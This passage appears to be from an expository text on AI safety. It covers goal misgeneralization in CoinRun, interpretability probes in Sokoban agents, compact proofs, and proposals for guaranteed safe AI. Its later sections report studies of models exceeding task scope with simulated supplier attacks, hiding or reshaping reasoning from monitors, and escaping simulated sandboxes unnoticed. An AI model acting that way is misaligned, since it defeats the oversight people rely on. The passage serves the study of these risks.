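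Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and that agent learned to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with another method, ACE, learned to pursue the coin without any reward information from the new levels, although it kept learning in them.

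More varied training doesn't always help so quickly. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in larger and larger regions around the corner, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Both choices are consistent with the training reward, because the rewarded object was always both yellow and a line.

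### What could have caught the mistake

A constraint on harm would not have ruled out the CoinRun agent's behaviour, because running past a coin harms nobody. An engineer could instead limit the share of runs that end without the coin. But the agent would have met a reasonable limit in the training levels, where running to the end also gets the coin.

Formal verification might have caught the failure if the specification had covered coins in every position, since a verifier could then search for a level where the agent misses the coin. Today's closed-loop verification tools would struggle with a network that plays from images. Even with a better tool, someone would have had to think of moving the coin. That person could instead have moved it in a few training levels, which would have been much easier than a proof and would have largely fixed the problem.

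Researchers had already inspected a CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). They trained a network on about 2 billion steps of the game. It received one small image at a time and returned a policy and a value estimate. The researchers grouped the signals in one of its middle layers into features and measured how much each feature raised or lowered the value estimate. Several features matched objects in the game, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

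The researchers checked the features by editing the network's weights. After an edit meant to blind the agent to buzzsaws, the share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, that share was 32.20%. The network must therefore have had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the inspection had missed.

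The inspection also showed that coins raised the value estimate, which could easily have misled a reader into thinking that the agent was pursuing the coin. When other researchers moved the coin, the same network ran past it too. In training the coin was always near the end wall, which made it hard to tell whether the coin or its surroundings raised the estimate. There was one small clue that the surroundings might matter. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a yellow-brown background shape for a coin, and the shape was next to a wall.

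Langosco and colleagues compared their agent's value estimates for 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. This suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the wall at the end of the level, not the coin.

Reaching the end wall was not the agent's goal either. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, even though the value estimate was highest just before the agent reached it. The policy was to move right, whatever the value estimate. An inspector who read only the value estimate would have misjudged the agent's goal even after the coin experiment.

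Hilton and colleagues also suggest that networks develop interpretable features only if their training is varied enough. With 100 training levels, two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of the features interpretable, and with 100,000 levels, between 70% and 96%. The judgements were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis highly unproven. If the hypothesis is right, inspectors would find an agent's features hardest to interpret where its training lacks variety, which is also where the agent is most likely to learn the wrong goal.

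### Reading plans inside a Sokoban agent

More recent work looks for an agent's plans instead of the objects it detects. Most of it uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is a network called DRC, which has three layers and runs them three times before each move. It has no built-in world model, but it solves more puzzles if it has extra time before moving.

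Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether their agent plans ahead. Each layer of its network stores 32 numbers for each square of the board.

1. They ran the agent on 3,000 puzzles and recorded where it went and which way it pushed boxes.
2. They trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, to predict the next direction in which a box would leave a square, or that none would. The probe saw only the 32 numbers for that square. Another probe predicted the agent's own movements.
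3. They added a probe's pattern for a different direction to the agent's memory and checked whether the agent changed its route.

The probes did much better than similar classifiers that saw only the board, so the agent's memory contained information about its future moves. For the third step, the researchers used puzzles with a short route and a long one, and counted a success only if the agent solved it by the long route.

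In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) applied similar probes to hard puzzles. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but they found it harder to change the agent's behaviour than to predict it. In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they didn't need probes, because many of the network's 96 channels (each holding one number per square) directly represent movement in one direction.

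| Study | What the researchers changed | Success with boxes | Success with the agent's own route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Memory, using probes, in specially designed puzzles | 56% to 81%, depending on the layer | 90% to 99% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Memory, using probes, in hard puzzles | 49% on average, 83% at best | 7% on average, 21% at best |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Channels, without probes | 86% | 53% |

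The "at best" figures count an intervention as successful if it could redirect the box or agent in at least one alternative direction. The agent often resisted pushes that would have left a box stuck. Bush and colleagues' high scores for the agent's route partly reflect easier puzzles, and random changes also succeeded about 30% of the time in those tests.

The 2025 study also explains how the network builds its plan. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the path and remove dead ends, and stronger paths suppress weaker ones. When the researchers erased the stored values in the 59 channels they had linked to paths, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The researchers also strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor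 of 1.4, which let an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 puzzle. That change would have been hard to guess without understanding the mechanism.

They could not label 21 of the channels and describe the network as only partially understood. Researchers also disagree about whether it searches in the usual sense. Bush and colleagues saw a strong resemblance to a search from both ends. The 2024 study found no sign that the network scores competing plans, but reported low confidence in that conclusion.

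A readable plan would help safety by showing the agent's intended actions before it takes them. An observer could then stop a Sokoban agent before an irreversible push. This works only if the agent has a plan, and Tree B has none because it reacts only to its current distance. Sokoban is also a convenient case because the network's memory has the same layout as the board.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

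The Sokoban studies belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computation a network performs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses such an understanding to prove that a network is accurate. Its test case is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, and the task is to pick the largest of K numbers.

One way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. If the input is four numbers that each have 64 possible values, this takes 64⁴ runs, about 16.8 million. Another way is to write a verifier that uses an explanation of how the network works to cover many inputs at once. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes two measures of success: how high a minimum accuracy the verifier can prove, and how little computation the proof needs.

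Understanding the toy network for the car helps an engineer prove how often it agrees with tree A. Interval bounds prove agreement only for distances up to 6, which cover 24 of the 40 states, or 60%. An engineer who understands that the distance cancels out from 7 onwards can prove 100% agreement without testing the states one by one. One who noticed the cancellation only from 8 onwards could prove 90%, so the proven percentage also measures how good the explanation is.

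The transformer experiments gave preliminary support for both ideas. Better understanding made proofs shorter, and tighter bounds indicated more faithful explanations. But the networks had a single layer and lacked components that larger transformers use, and the proofs produced no new insights about these networks.

The main obstacle was an accumulation of small errors with no structure. Suppose the toy network had 100 more units, each randomly adding or subtracting about 0.01. Their total would usually be around 0.1, too small to change the car's action, since the score is always 0.5 or −0.5 at whole distances. A worst-case proof must allow for a total of 1, so it would fail. *Compact Proofs* suggests settling for guarantees about typical errors. This may be more practical, but it would give up the certainty that makes a proof attractive.

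*Evaluating Explanations* cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Even a much larger compact proof would need a specification, because a compact proof bounds accuracy on a stated set of inputs. A proof that the CoinRun agent nearly always gets the coin in levels like its training levels could be correct without showing how the agent behaves in other levels.

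### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, including agents that browse websites, write code and use other software. These agents act by writing text and sending commands to tools. A constrained MDP needs a cost for each action, but no simple formula can detect harm in arbitrary text. Developers therefore rely heavily on instructions in ordinary language, which can also be incomplete.

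The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra carried out a simulated attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks became much less frequent when the researchers added that anything not listed was out of scope. The gap in the instructions was clearly part of the problem, but not all of it, since Astra often acknowledged the scope of the task in its reasoning before going beyond it.

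Monitors are a rough counterpart to shields. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice of using one language model to review another's actions, its written reasoning or both, so that the monitor can block harmful actions. Unlike the shields for the toy car, such a monitor is not proven to catch every violation.

Proofs about the policy itself seem far off, since closed-loop tools and compact proofs have so far handled only small networks. Properties of a language model's output are easier to prove. Claude, for example, has produced proofs about software libraries, which apply to the code regardless of the model's reasons for writing it.

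### Reasoning that becomes less visible

Written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, has been the most readable part of these systems. Unlike an explanation added afterwards, it may include intermediate steps that the model needs to write out to solve a hard problem. If the model can solve the problem without writing them out, a monitor may see nothing useful.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to the figures in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the test solved problems that would take the student at most about 6 minutes.

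Models are also getting better at controlling their written reasoning. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* described in March 2026 an OpenAI study in which 13 models altered their reasoning as instructed in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Financial Express reports that, for reasoning of moderate length, Astra did so in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. These tests measure ability, and AISI gives no figure for how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use. AISI's tests also found that models still struggle to leave things out consistently when their reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words.

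AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when harmful behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

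The decline was partly expected. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had used 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight was likely to change. The December report found that some of the properties were weakening faster than its authors had expected.

A model that shows less of its reasoning doesn't necessarily behave worse. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, such a result is less reassuring when the model is harder to monitor.

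One response, which OpenAI says it is investigating, is to monitor the network's internal activity instead of its text. The Sokoban probes are a small example. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that information about the task could be decoded from a language-model agent, but that changing a single layer could not easily steer the agent. Changing all the layers at once always altered its action. The information seems to be spread across the network, so a plan may be harder to isolate in this agent than in the Sokoban agent.

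### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious alternative to monitoring, in which a verifier would use a world model and a safety specification to produce a quantitative safety guarantee for an AI system.

A shield for the toy car has the same components on a tiny scale, and the proposal would extend them to advanced AI. Its supporters would accept a set of world models or specifications, or a probability distribution over them, instead of a single exact one. The guarantee can also be probabilistic.

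The incompleteness argument applies to the specification. "The car never hits the wall" is easy to formalise, but "the assistant does not harm anyone" requires a definition of harm that covers situations nobody has thought of. Supporters can reply that a narrow specification is still worth having, and the proofs about software libraries support this. But a narrower definition of safety leaves more behaviour outside the guarantee.

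The world model may be just as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues say it should include every potential future effect relevant to the specification, though it needn't describe the whole world. Where engineers are unsure, it should preferably overestimate what could happen. This caution can make a shield more restrictive. When the car's shield had to allow for failing brakes, the car had to leave more room. A shield that had to allow for a dog at any point on the road might never let the car set off.

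A model that predicts well isn't necessarily safe to rely on either. Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors can also enter through observations, memory, plan evaluation or how the system carries out its actions. Even the world model behind Rieder and colleagues' highway shield didn't quite match the simulator, although its designers knew exactly which world it had to describe.

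*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) makes a more optimistic proposal, in which agents learn a predictive model and a symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. The agent would keep refining both and correct any departure from its specification. The paper cites existing methods for measuring how far a simplified model departs from the original. But an agent can measure such errors only for things its model represents, so this approach would help more with uncertainty about the brakes than with a dog the model doesn't include.

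A probability distribution over world models can still leave out something relevant. Suppose a verifier proves that a system is safe with probability 99.99% if the world model includes everything relevant, and engineers are 95% confident that it does. The proof supports only about 95% confidence that the system is safe, and a better verifier would hardly raise that number. Improving the world model would help more. That is feasible for a shuttle on a closed road, but a general assistant's world model would have to include the people who act on its answers.
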